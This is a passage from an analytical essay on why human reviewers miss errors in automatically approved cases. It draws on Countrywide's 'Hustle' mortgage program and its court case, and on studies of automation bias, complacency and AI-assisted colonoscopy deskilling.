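| Review and clear the conditions | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Clear the loan to close | Underwriter | The same loan processor |

To start quickly, the division suspended its training and certification requirements. It authorized processors to do underwriting work although they had not completed basic underwriter training. This work included deciding whether the income on a stated-income loan was reasonable. Borrowers did not document their income on these loans, so the decision depended heavily on the judgement of the person reading the file.

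The division also set each specialist a goal of funding 30 loans a month, or about three every two working days. One of HSSL's "guiding principles" was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward." From August 1, 2007, the division paid bonuses for funding loans and for a short "turn time", the time a loan spent in the process, and it reduced the pay of people who missed their targets. Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, suspended the pay penalty for specialists who scored badly on a measure called Quality of Grade. Managers ran speed competitions, and the division later cut base pay so that earnings depended more on bonuses.

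The division had increased the penalty for refusing a loan and removed most of the penalty for approving a bad one. A specialist who held back a doubtful file fell behind on the target of 30 and got nothing for it.

Full Spectrum had already tried a similar arrangement in its New Customer Acquisition group, which gave processors funding quotas and let them clear loans to close. According to the brief, some processors could not leave at night until they had approved a loan, and employees complained that the pressure was driving some of them to clear conditions fraudulently. HSSL took on many of the same processors and managers. The complaints support the pressure view more directly than any defect rate does, because someone who fraudulently clears a condition knows that the borrower has not met it, whereas an anchored reviewer believes that the loan is sound.

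### What the internal reviews found

The division's quality assurance staff reviewed loans before funding, and a separate corporate department audited them again afterwards, a step called quality control. The trial judge summarised the results of both reviews in *Memorandum Order* (Rakoff, 2015). Quality assurance rated 41% of the loans in the HSSL pilot "high risk", meaning they had serious problems that could make them ineligible for sale. By the fall of 2007, after the full launch, the figure was well over 80%. The division corrected only 5% of the errors behind these ratings before funding the loans.

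In the first quarter of 2008, the corporate auditors found about 30% of the division's loans "severely unsatisfactory", their term for loans ineligible for sale to investors such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This figure included some loans from outside HSSL. According to the government, the rate was more than twice that of Countrywide's other divisions. An internal review identified the HSSL changes as the "root causes" of the decline.

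Managers knew about the early results but extended HSSL to riskier products, including stated-income loans. In late November 2007, when the division was short of its sales projections, Mairone ordered staff to send quality reports only to her and to stop notifying specialists of their errors. Specialists who wanted to do careful work would then have had trouble finding out whether they were doing it. Mairone also suspended on-site coaching, ended mandatory checklists and extended the suspension of the Quality of Grade penalty.

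Employees objected without success. Edward O'Donnell, who later brought the case as a whistleblower, forwarded colleagues' fears that the company would "just fund everything and worry about it later". According to the brief, Mairone answered, "sounds like it may work."

HSSL ended in May 2008. By the government's count, Countrywide had sold Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac 28,882 HSSL loans for about $5 billion, though the bank argued that some 11,000 of these came from field branches that did not use the process. For the trial, the government's statistician, Charles Cowan, drew a random sample of 600 loans, and an underwriting expert, Ira Holt, reviewed 526 of them. Holt judged about 43% of those materially defective, meaning they fell short of the "investment quality" Countrywide had promised.

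### An approval as a reason to remove the reviewer

Qualified underwriters never saw most HSSL loans. Loans with an "accept" went into HSSL, and managers treated the "accept" as grounds for doing without an underwriter. Most of these loans therefore don't fit the simplest version of the pressure view, in which a qualified underwriter sees "accept", has doubts and decides that a refusal isn't worth the trouble.

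This would appeal to a manager under pressure to cut costs. An underwriter's salary and the days a file spends on the underwriter's desk appear in every report. The bad loans that the underwriter stops do not appear anywhere, and a good program leaves few of them to stop. The program has already classified the credit risk as acceptable, so the underwriter seems to be repeating its work.

But the underwriter at Full Spectrum had been making checks that CLUES could not make. A CLUES "accept" depended on the figures that a processor had typed in, and on conditions that somebody still had to check. If a processor entered $8,000 a month for a borrower who earned $5,000, CLUES would use the wrong income, and the underwriter was the person most likely to notice. The division used the "accept" to justify dropping the underwriter's checks, even though the "accept" relied on them. Under HSSL, the same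 processor looked at the $8,000 a second time, with a monthly target to meet and less training than an underwriter.

HSSL changed all three parts of the reviewer's standard at once. Untrained specialists were probably less able to spot a defect, the bonuses gave them reason to demand more evidence before stopping a loan, and the turn-time targets left them less time to look. Only the higher threshold for evidence fits the view that an approval makes refusal costly. The loss of skill came from replacing the reviewer and would have occurred even if specialists had been free to refuse as many loans as they liked.

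### The comparison the jury did not hear

HSSL made matters worse only if the defect rate would have been lower than 43% without it. An expert for the bank was ready to testify that it would not have been. Using the results of the government's own experts, he estimated that about 41% of the loans Full Spectrum originated outside HSSL were materially defective. The trial judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant to whether Countrywide had deceived the buyers of the HSSL loans, since selling other bad loans would not excuse selling these.

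That may be a reasonable position on fraud, but it leaves out whether HSSL loans were worse than other loans, which matters most for the question of cause. Bank of America's *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants* (2015) pointed out that the government had accused HSSL of causing a "precipitous drop" in quality. The brief also quoted Cowan's testimony at a pretrial hearing. He said that he had stopped the loan review because "we hadn't found a difference between Hustle, non-Hustle", and that finishing it would only have shown a higher defect rate among the other loans. The government replied that Cowan had not analysed the other loans and had been answering hypothetical questions.

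If the 526 reviewed loans were a random sample, the margin of error on the 43% is about four percentage points, so the gap between 43% and 41% is too small to be meaningful. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that HSSL did not raise the defect rate.

The government replied that Full Spectrum had applied many of the same practices to its other loans, including the speed bonuses, the suspended penalty and approval by people who were not underwriters. According to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the division extended HSSL-type practices to its field branches in December 2007, and the defect rate there was over 66% the next month. If most of the comparison loans went through much the same process, one would expect a similar defect rate, and the similarity cannot show whether the process did any harm. If underwriters reviewed most of them in the old way, the similarity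 suggests that the underwriters were not catching many defects to begin with. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who reviewed each comparison loan, and neither brief gives a breakdown.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a defect. The bank preferred the final quality control reports, which put the division's material defect rate between 4.4% and 9.8%. It said this was well within the normal range, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac found defects in 18 to 25% of the loans they sampled from all lenders. The government said the industry standard was 4%, and that the final reports were unreliable because the division had paid staff to get findings of defects overturned, through schemes such as the "Sprint Incentive" and the "Poker Run". Some of the reversals could have been legitimate, for example if staff found a missing document, but reversals that staff were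 paid to obtain are weak evidence that the original findings were wrong.

Defence witnesses said that the quality assurance reviews measured procedure, and a file can break a procedural rule even though the borrower is able to pay. Rakoff rejected this argument, noting that even Mairone had accepted that some findings, such as those on appraisals, bore on loan quality. Still, a "high risk" rate of 80% before funding does not mean that 80% of the loans were bad.

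### What the appeal decided

After the verdict, Rakoff imposed penalties of about $1.27 billion on the bank and $1 million on Mairone. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016) and ordered the trial court to enter judgment for the defendants. Countrywide had promised the quality of its loans in contracts it signed before these events, and the government had offered no evidence that Countrywide intended to break that promise when making it. Without such evidence, the judges held, knowingly delivering bad loans was at most an intentional breach of contract. Orrick's *Second Circuit Reverses SDNY Judgment* (2016) adds that the government had not tried to prove any later false statement outside the contracts. The legal news service Law360 reported that in August 2016 the court refused to rehear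 the case, and that the Justice Department let the deadline for a further appeal pass that November.

The defendants were therefore not liable for fraud, and HSSL is not a proven case of it. But the court did not find that the loans were good. In this kind of appeal, judges must read the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, and these judges did so. They also did not decide whether Rakoff should have let the jury hear about the other loans, because their ruling on intent made that question irrelevant.

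The causal question was therefore never settled in court. Even a perfect comparison of HSSL with the old process would not have fully settled it, because within a few months the division changed the reviewers, their training, their pay, the feedback they received and the mix of loans. Countrywide had also acknowledged by August 2007 that its credit quality had been falling since 2006, before HSSL existed. To isolate the cost of refusing, the division would have had to give comparable accepted loans to equally trained people and pay only some of them for speed.

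The case shows that a lender can remove most of the reasons to refuse a loan while still calling the process review, and that managers can use an automated approval to defend that decision. It cannot show how many of the defects came from specialists who saw a problem and let it pass rather than from specialists who missed it.

### Who paid when an accepted loan was bad

A lender's reasons to check an accepted loan depend on who bears the loss if the loan fails. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought too many loans to underwrite each one again, so they relied on the lender's promise that every loan was of investment quality. This broadly meant that the borrower could be expected to repay, that the property was adequate security and that the lender had followed the rules. If a loan did not meet this standard, they could make the lender buy it back.

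Countrywide remained answerable for loans that CLUES had accepted. At the HSSL trial, witnesses from the two companies testified that they had never waived the promise of investment quality and that it applied to every loan they bought.

A loan can go wrong because the facts in the file were false, or because the borrower was a bad risk even though the facts were true. A buyer could hold the lender responsible for the accuracy of the facts and accept responsibility itself for the judgement of risk, particularly if its own program had made that judgement. The trial evidence does not establish that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac did this for accepted loans, so any effect on how closely lenders checked is an inference.

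With such relief for the credit judgement, an underwriter who thought an accepted borrower had too much debt would have no financial reason to object on the lender's behalf. The lender could sell the loan and leave the risk with the buyer, while a refusal would only lose it the sale. This would be the clearest case of costly refusal, and it would not require anyone to be biased or careless. But the lender would still have good reason to check pay slips and bank statements, because it would remain liable if they were false. Relief for the credit judgement could therefore explain why underwriters stopped second-guessing the program, but not why Full Spectrum stopped having them validate the data.

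Even full liability gives a lender only a limited incentive to check loans. Suppose each defective loan has a one in ten chance of being returned to the lender, at a cost of $50,000. The expected cost of a defective loan is then $5,000. If 1.2% of accepted loans are defective, as in the earlier example, a perfect check saves the lender $60 a loan and may not be worth an underwriter's time. If 43% are defective, it saves $2,150. A lender that believes the rate is 1.2% will drop the check, and will then have fewer ways to discover that the rate is closer to 43%. Full Spectrum did not have this excuse, because it had the pilot results.

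Liability also has to fall on the person who signs. Countrywide could lose money on a bad loan long after funding it, but a specialist's bonus depended on that month's loans. While the Quality of Grade penalty was suspended, a defective loan did not reduce the specialist's pay. Countrywide was also supposed to report defects to the loans' buyers, but according to the government it reported only six HSSL loans.

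### An experiment on the cost of correcting

HSSL changed too much at once to isolate the effect of making refusal burdensome. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a very small version of that burden with random assignment. Its 2,784 participants, all Americans recruited through a website for paid online tasks, checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a value presented as an AI's reading of it, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

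All participants saw the same ten tables. On the first three, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others, which made no difference to how they handled the rest. The researchers scored the other seven tables, four of which had wrong values. Accepting a value took one click for everyone. To reject a value, half of the participants only had to mark it incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

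Having to type the right answer reduced the number of corrections. Participants who had to do so let more wrong values through, as the pressure view predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results, at 68% against 66%, and the same after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. The paper's abstract says that the typing requirement reduced engagement and encouraged people to accept incorrect suggestions, which is accurate but leaves out the reduction in correct values people rejected.

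The combination of more misses and fewer false alarms fits a higher decision threshold. Participants seem to have needed stronger grounds for rejecting a value once a rejection took more work, without getting worse at telling right values from wrong ones. Requiring reasons can also improve refusals as well as discourage them, which is another possible explanation for the drop in false alarms. Participants had to find the correct value in the table before typing it, and some may have discovered then that the AI was right.

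The accuracy score gave equal weight to a miss and a false alarm. The same change in behaviour would harm a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than on a lost customer.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus for accuracy. They found a slight increase in corrections, too small to matter, and no gain in accuracy. This counts against the pressure view, because if people accept doubtful answers to avoid the nuisance of rejecting them, a bonus for being right should lead them to reject more. The researchers also found no sign that the effect of the typing depended on whether a bonus was offered.

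The bonus was weak, however. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate 10%, so it was worth 7.5 pence to an average participant, on top of a fee of £1.95. Participants had to type immediately at every rejection, while the bonus was unlikely and came after the task was over. A processor at Full Spectrum had much more at stake. The result doesn't show that money has no effect on reviewers, nor that the HSSL bonuses were harmless, since those rewarded speed rather than accuracy.

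The participants' results count against the idea that reviewers would catch the errors if they were paid to. Participants rejected 82% of values with a misspelled number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus cannot give reviewers that knowledge during a task. By the same reasoning, restoring the quality penalty at Full Spectrum might have made specialists more cautious without teaching them to recognise an implausible income.

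The experiment also leaves out most of what discourages people from refusing at work. Participants had no manager or impatient customer and did not have to defend their rejections to anyone. They changed their behaviour to avoid typing a number. Stronger deterrents might well have larger effects, but that is an extrapolation from a ten-table task. Every value in the task came from the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how people would have done without it.

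Finally, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week before the task. Those who viewed AI more favourably let more of its errors through and were less accurate, even when the analysis adjusted for the time they spent on the task. The effort of rejecting a value cannot explain this difference, because the researchers assigned the typing requirement at random.

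## The view that repeated approvals wear down attention and skill

On the view that approvals wear reviewers down, most of the harm comes from the hundreds of correct approvals that precede a file, and little from the verdict on the file itself. The reviewer learns that checking finds nothing and gets less practice at spotting errors. An experiment that tests people on only their first few cases would then miss most of the damage. Participants in the emissions experiment checked ten tables, and each of the Greek teachers marked one exercise, whereas an underwriter may sign ten approved loans a day for years.

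*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and finds that only 51 addressed the possibility that people change as they use it. It also defines the effects that a better trial would measure. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose four groups of equally able underwriters review the same defective files.

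| Past year | Today | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| No program | No verdict shown | 80% |
| No program | "Accept" shown | 70% |
| Program's approvals | "Accept" shown | 40% |
| Program's approvals | No verdict shown | 60% |

The immediate effect is the 10-point drop when underwriters see their first approval. The habituation effect is the further 30-point drop among those who have seen approvals all year. Together they make up the global effect of 40 points, which is what the lender eventually loses by adopting the program. The skilling effect, 20 points here, is the difference between the two groups that see no verdict today, so hiding the verdict does not remove it.

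To estimate all of these, Wang and Baiocchi propose having reviewers start and stop using the program at randomly chosen times, with some using it throughout and some never using it. Trials that switch the advice on and off from case to case can produce biased estimates, because reviewers carry habits from one case into the next.

### Attention to a reliable program

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, automation researchers broadly agree that "complacency" occurs when a person monitors an automated system less often than some norm requires and performs worse as a result. It is more likely with highly reliable systems, and it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment that the article describes, people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

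A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey first brought together the research behind this view. As *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises it, complacency and automation bias both involve a lack of monitoring, with inattention playing a central role. Workload makes them worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a program's errors when the program has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is ending.

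In the earlier example, one approved file in 82 was defective. An underwriter who reviews ten approved files a day would meet a defective one about every eight working days, and might never find out if they missed it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites a long line of research showing that people become worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. A reviewer could lose sensitivity to defects in this way without ever deciding to trust the program.

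Calling a reviewer complacent requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. If checking takes time and the program is nearly always right, a sensible person will check less and will sometimes miss a failure. People with heavy workloads often consciously decide to rely on imperfect automation. A missed failure alone therefore does not show complacency. It is also unclear how far a decline in attention during one long session of watching a display applies to an underwriter who reads separate files, takes breaks and goes home at night.

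### When defects become rare

A good program removes most defects before a person sees the files. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30 or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

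Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets were present in about half of cases and when they were present in at most 30%, usually 2 to 5%. Rarity raised the decision threshold by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), a very large effect, but did not reliably change sensitivity. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

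The true shift is probably smaller than reported. Small studies found larger shifts than large studies did, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

In 2018, David Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect in an experiment described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents. People sorted coloured dots that ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple. When blue dots became rare, people widened the category and began to call some of the purple ones blue. An underwriter who responded this way to a shortage of bad loans would start refusing files for oddities that used to pass, so wrongful refusals would rise but misses would not.

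Feedback explains much of the difference. Searchers who are told after every answer whether they were right learn that "nothing there" is usually correct, so they come to expect nothing and demand more evidence before reporting a target. Without feedback, a person who has answered "not blue" twenty times cannot tell whether blue dots have become rare or their own answers have become too strict, and may start calling more dots blue. In the pooled studies, the threshold shifted by about one standard deviation more when people had feedback after each answer, although the estimate is imprecise (0.1 to 1.9).

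Widening also depends on the kind of task, and appears most clearly when people classify one item at a time along a continuous scale. When they search for something more definite, removing feedback tends to weaken or eliminate the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, that reluctance disappeared, and the results leaned slightly toward greater willingness to report it.

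Reviewers at work seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for many real jobs, as Caruso and colleagues acknowledge. However, feedback seems to produce the effect largely because people learn from it how rare the targets are, and an underwriter could learn the same thing from an "accept" at the top of a file. This inference from experiments on rarity needs to be tested with actual approvals.

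Both effects could occur in the same underwriter. As bad loans became rare, the underwriter might miss more forged pay slips, which are like targets in a search because each is either in the file or not. The underwriter might also grow fussier about whether a self-employed borrower's income is "stable", which is more like judging the colour of a dot.

A higher threshold is not necessarily worse, as the bank deposit example showed. The wearing-down view draws support from evidence that the threshold persists after the conditions that produced it have changed. Volunteers who had just completed a run in which skin lesions were rare, with feedback, remained more conservative in the next run, whatever its mix of cases. Wolfe and colleagues also found the reverse. A short burst of frequent targets with feedback made searchers more willing to report targets in the long run of rare ones that followed,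 which is one reason to plant test cases among real ones. These experiments show habits carrying over within a session, which is far from showing that they persist over months of work.

### Checking after someone else has checked

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. The effect is stronger when their partner does the job well, when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when their work duplicates what their partner has already done. All three conditions may well apply to someone reviewing cases that a machine has already approved.

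*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

Their own experiment replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurry except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. Some students worked alone, and the others received boards on which an industrial robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds, then missed five of the 24 in the last. Students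 working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, a miss rate of 15%, while students working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%.

In the three rounds before the robot's first miss, the two groups uncovered about the same share of each board and spent about as long on it. They also rated their own effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept moving the mouse but took in less of what they saw. If so, a lender that monitors its underwriters by minutes per file or documents opened could miss a similar loss of attention.

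The result is fragile because it rests on five defects per student, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. It is also unclear whether sharing the task caused the gap. By the last round, the students working alone had spent about an hour looking for unmarked defects. Those working with the robot had never encountered one, had less practice at finding them, and had good reason to trust the robot. Complacency, the rarity of unmarked defects and lack of practice would each produce the same gap. In another experiment, people filling gift bags with cotton balls worked just as fast with a robot or human partner as they did alone.

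Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains lower effort through incentives. The better a program is, the less a person gains by thinking hard about its advice. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time and an attentive recruiter corrects half of its errors, for a combined accuracy of 90%. If the firm then buys a program that is right 88% of the time, an attentive recruiter would raise accuracy to 94%, but one who has stopped paying attention would leave it at 88%, lower than the firm had with the weaker program.

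To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a description quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Big Think reports that recruiters with a better program did worse than those with a poorer one. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve over time, while those with the poorer program did.

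Because both groups had a program, this comparison is better evidence of the effect of reliability than the comparison between students with and without a robot. The difference in learning also suggests that the gap would widen with time. But reviewing 44 résumés is a short task, and recruiters do not normally estimate mathematical ability from a résumé. People with more expertise in the task, or a longer-term stake in the results, might behave differently.

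### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A reviewer who has lost skill cannot find defects just by concentrating, as an inattentive one can. The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor may treat the absence of a mark much as an underwriter treats an "accept", even though the systems do not approve anything.

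Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result held after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

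The patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so some may have hurried. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

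The detection rate with AI makes the change in patients look more important. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. If AI helps, as many randomised trials have found, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors' performance had declined by more than AI could make up, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that such a decline may also have exaggerated AI's benefit in other trials. But fewer adenomas among the patients would explain the lower detection rates both with and without AI.

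The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which weakens a common objection to the study's evidence of skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the study's other measures, which did not decline significantly. But this drop of about 20% was roughly in proportion to the main result, and it narrowly missed significance because the measure varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay flat.

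Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost skill. They did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they were still getting practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to dismiss the possibility of an unrelated decline over time, but it counts equally against a loss of skill caused by the AI. They attribute the decline to the doctors becoming less motivated, focused and responsible when working alone, which is closer to complacency.

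In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation" for how clinicians practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. They argued that this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

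A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
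|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's last phase differed significantly from its first. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first (0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths.

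Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once the AI is gone. A temporary decline would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the AI. If they had largely ignored it, it would have had little effect on their later performance. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their improvement could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

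Okumura and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They found in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection without AI did not decline over three years. A letter about their data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients in the two kinds of room may also explain this result, but an overall detection rate can still hold steady while doctors get worse at finding the most serious growths.

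In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. This laboratory difference may not reflect lost skill, because the participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes getting around these problems by introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing their unaided performance along the way. At any moment, some teams would have used the tool for longer than others, but a change in patients or policy would affect them all. Until someone runs such a trial on reviewers, loss of skill remains the least certain of these mechanisms.

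### Hiding the verdict after years of approvals

Hiding the verdict should restore reviewers' judgement at once if approvals only anchor them, but hiding it on one file will not be enough if approvals have worn down their attention and skill. The underwriter still expects the file to be sound, reads it with habits formed on thousands of sound files, and may no longer know what a forged pay slip looks like. In the invented figures above, the catch rate rises from 40% to 60% and stays there, below the original 80%.

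The shortfall should be larger in underwriters who have used the program longer, and absent in equally trained newcomers. It should also appear on files the program has never assessed. How long it lasts would help identify the cause. Underwriters who miss defects because they expect few should adjust fairly quickly once defective files become common again, but those who have lost the skill would need practice on real defects and someone to point out what they missed. A lender that hid the verdicts for one afternoon and saw little improvement could wrongly conclude that the approvals had done no harm.

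## The view that reviewers are right to look less closely

When a program removes most of the bad loans, a smaller share of the files that reach the underwriter are bad. An underwriter who treats approved files like any others will refuse many sound borrowers to stop a few bad loans. On this view, looking less closely at approved files is part of doing the job well, and many of the missed defects are worth accepting. Explanations based on anchoring, pressure and worn-down attention instead treat lighter review as a fault, either in the reviewer or in the way an employer has arranged the work.

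### How much evidence a refusal needs

Suppose an underwriter wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Refusing a file is then the right decision when

chance of a defect × cost of a missed defect > chance the file is sound × cost of a wrongful refusal

Those chances depend partly on how common defects are and partly on what the underwriter finds in the file. The strength of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more common it is in defective files than in sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a defect after the finding are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The underwriter should therefore refuse the file when

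likelihood ratio > odds beforehand that the file is sound × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a missed defect)

In the running example, approval raised the odds that a file is sound from 9:1 to 81:1, so a reviewer needs evidence nine times as strong to refuse it, however serious each of the two mistakes is.

| Cost of a missed defect | Ratio needed, unsorted file | Ratio needed, approved file |
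|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrongful refusal | 9 | 81 |
| 10 times as much | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 50 times as much | 0.18 | 1.6 |

The unexplained bank deposit in the earlier example, with a ratio of 10, was too weak to justify refusing an approved file when the two mistakes were equally bad. It is strong enough if missing a defect is ten times as bad as refusing a sound file.

A required ratio below 1 means that the underwriter should refuse a file unless it contains positive evidence that the loan is sound. This rule applies to unsorted files when a missed defect is ten times as costly. After an automated approval, the underwriter can sign unless something looks wrong, so a reviewer who checks less because of the approval may be responding sensibly.

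However, the formula gives the right answer only if the underwriter uses the ratio for approved files, which may differ from the ratio for files in general. If the program has already counted a late payment against the borrower, an underwriter who counts it again gives it too much weight. Evidence that the program never received can be stronger for approved files than for files in general.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 defective files contain forged pay slips. Mismatched fonts appear on half of the forged slips, in none of the other defective files and in 1% of sound files. Before the program sorts the files, mismatched fonts are ten times as common in defective files as in sound ones (10% against 1%). If the program then removes every defective file except ten with forged pay slips, mismatched fonts become 50 times as common in defective files (50% against 1%). An approved file with mismatched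 fonts then has a 38% chance of being defective, compared with 11% if the ratio had stayed at 10. The underwriter therefore has good reason to look less closely at the things the program checks, but much less reason to do so with pay slips.

### What a second check is worth

The running example compared two reviewers of approved files who are equally good at spotting defects, but one demands more evidence before refusing a loan and misses 70% of the defects. The more careful reviewer stops five more defective loans but also refuses about 78 more sound borrowers, or roughly 16 for each additional defective loan stopped. The lender is better off with the reviewer who demands more evidence unless a missed defect costs more than 16 wrongful refusals.

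The same two reviewers would compare very differently on unsorted files. The careful one would stop 50 more defective loans and make about 86 more wrongful refusals, or fewer than two for each additional defective loan stopped.

Checking approved files less closely also leaves more time for the referred ones. Suppose underwriters have 500 hours for the 1,000 files, or half an hour each, and catch 60% of defects at that pace. If they instead spend an hour on each of the 180 referred files, they have about 23 minutes for each approved one. Suppose they then catch 80% of the defects in referred files and 50% of those in approved files. The total caught rises from 60 to 77, because 90 of the 100 defects are in the referred files. The miss rate on approved files rises from 40% to 50%, but the lender makes fewer bad loans. Researchers who measured only the approved files would conclude that the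 program had made human review worse.

Economists have studied how one check should affect the next. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of deciding which projects to accept. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau screens every project and passes those it accepts to an upper bureau, and a project goes ahead only if the upper bureau accepts it too. In a "polyarchy", two firms screen projects separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. Each screener estimates a project's value with some random error and accepts the project if the estimate is above a cutoff.

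If each bureau accepts a given project with probability *p*, the project passes both levels of the hierarchy with probability *p*². Two bureaus that each accept 90% of good projects will together accept only 81%. A second check at the same standard removes more bad projects but also loses more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the most profitable cutoff is lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. The lower bureau can be lenient because the upper bureau will recheck the projects it accepts, and the upper bureau can be lenient because the lower one has already checked them.

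Two-stage review resembles the hierarchy, except that a mortgage application the program did not accept usually went to an underwriter and could still succeed. The model supports a more lenient second check, but it assumes that both bureaus want the same total profit and that the cutoffs are chosen together. In a real company, both stages may become too lenient if programmers loosen the software because an underwriter will look at each file, while underwriters relax because they remember how strict the software used to be.

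### Freddie Mac's underwriters against its scorecard

How much an underwriter can add to the software's assessment depends on how well each predicts default. Freddie Mac compared the two in the 1990s, using about 1,000 loans it had bought from a major lender through Affordable Gold, its programme for lower-income borrowers. Its quality-control staff had found that the loans' risk characteristics fell outside its guidelines.

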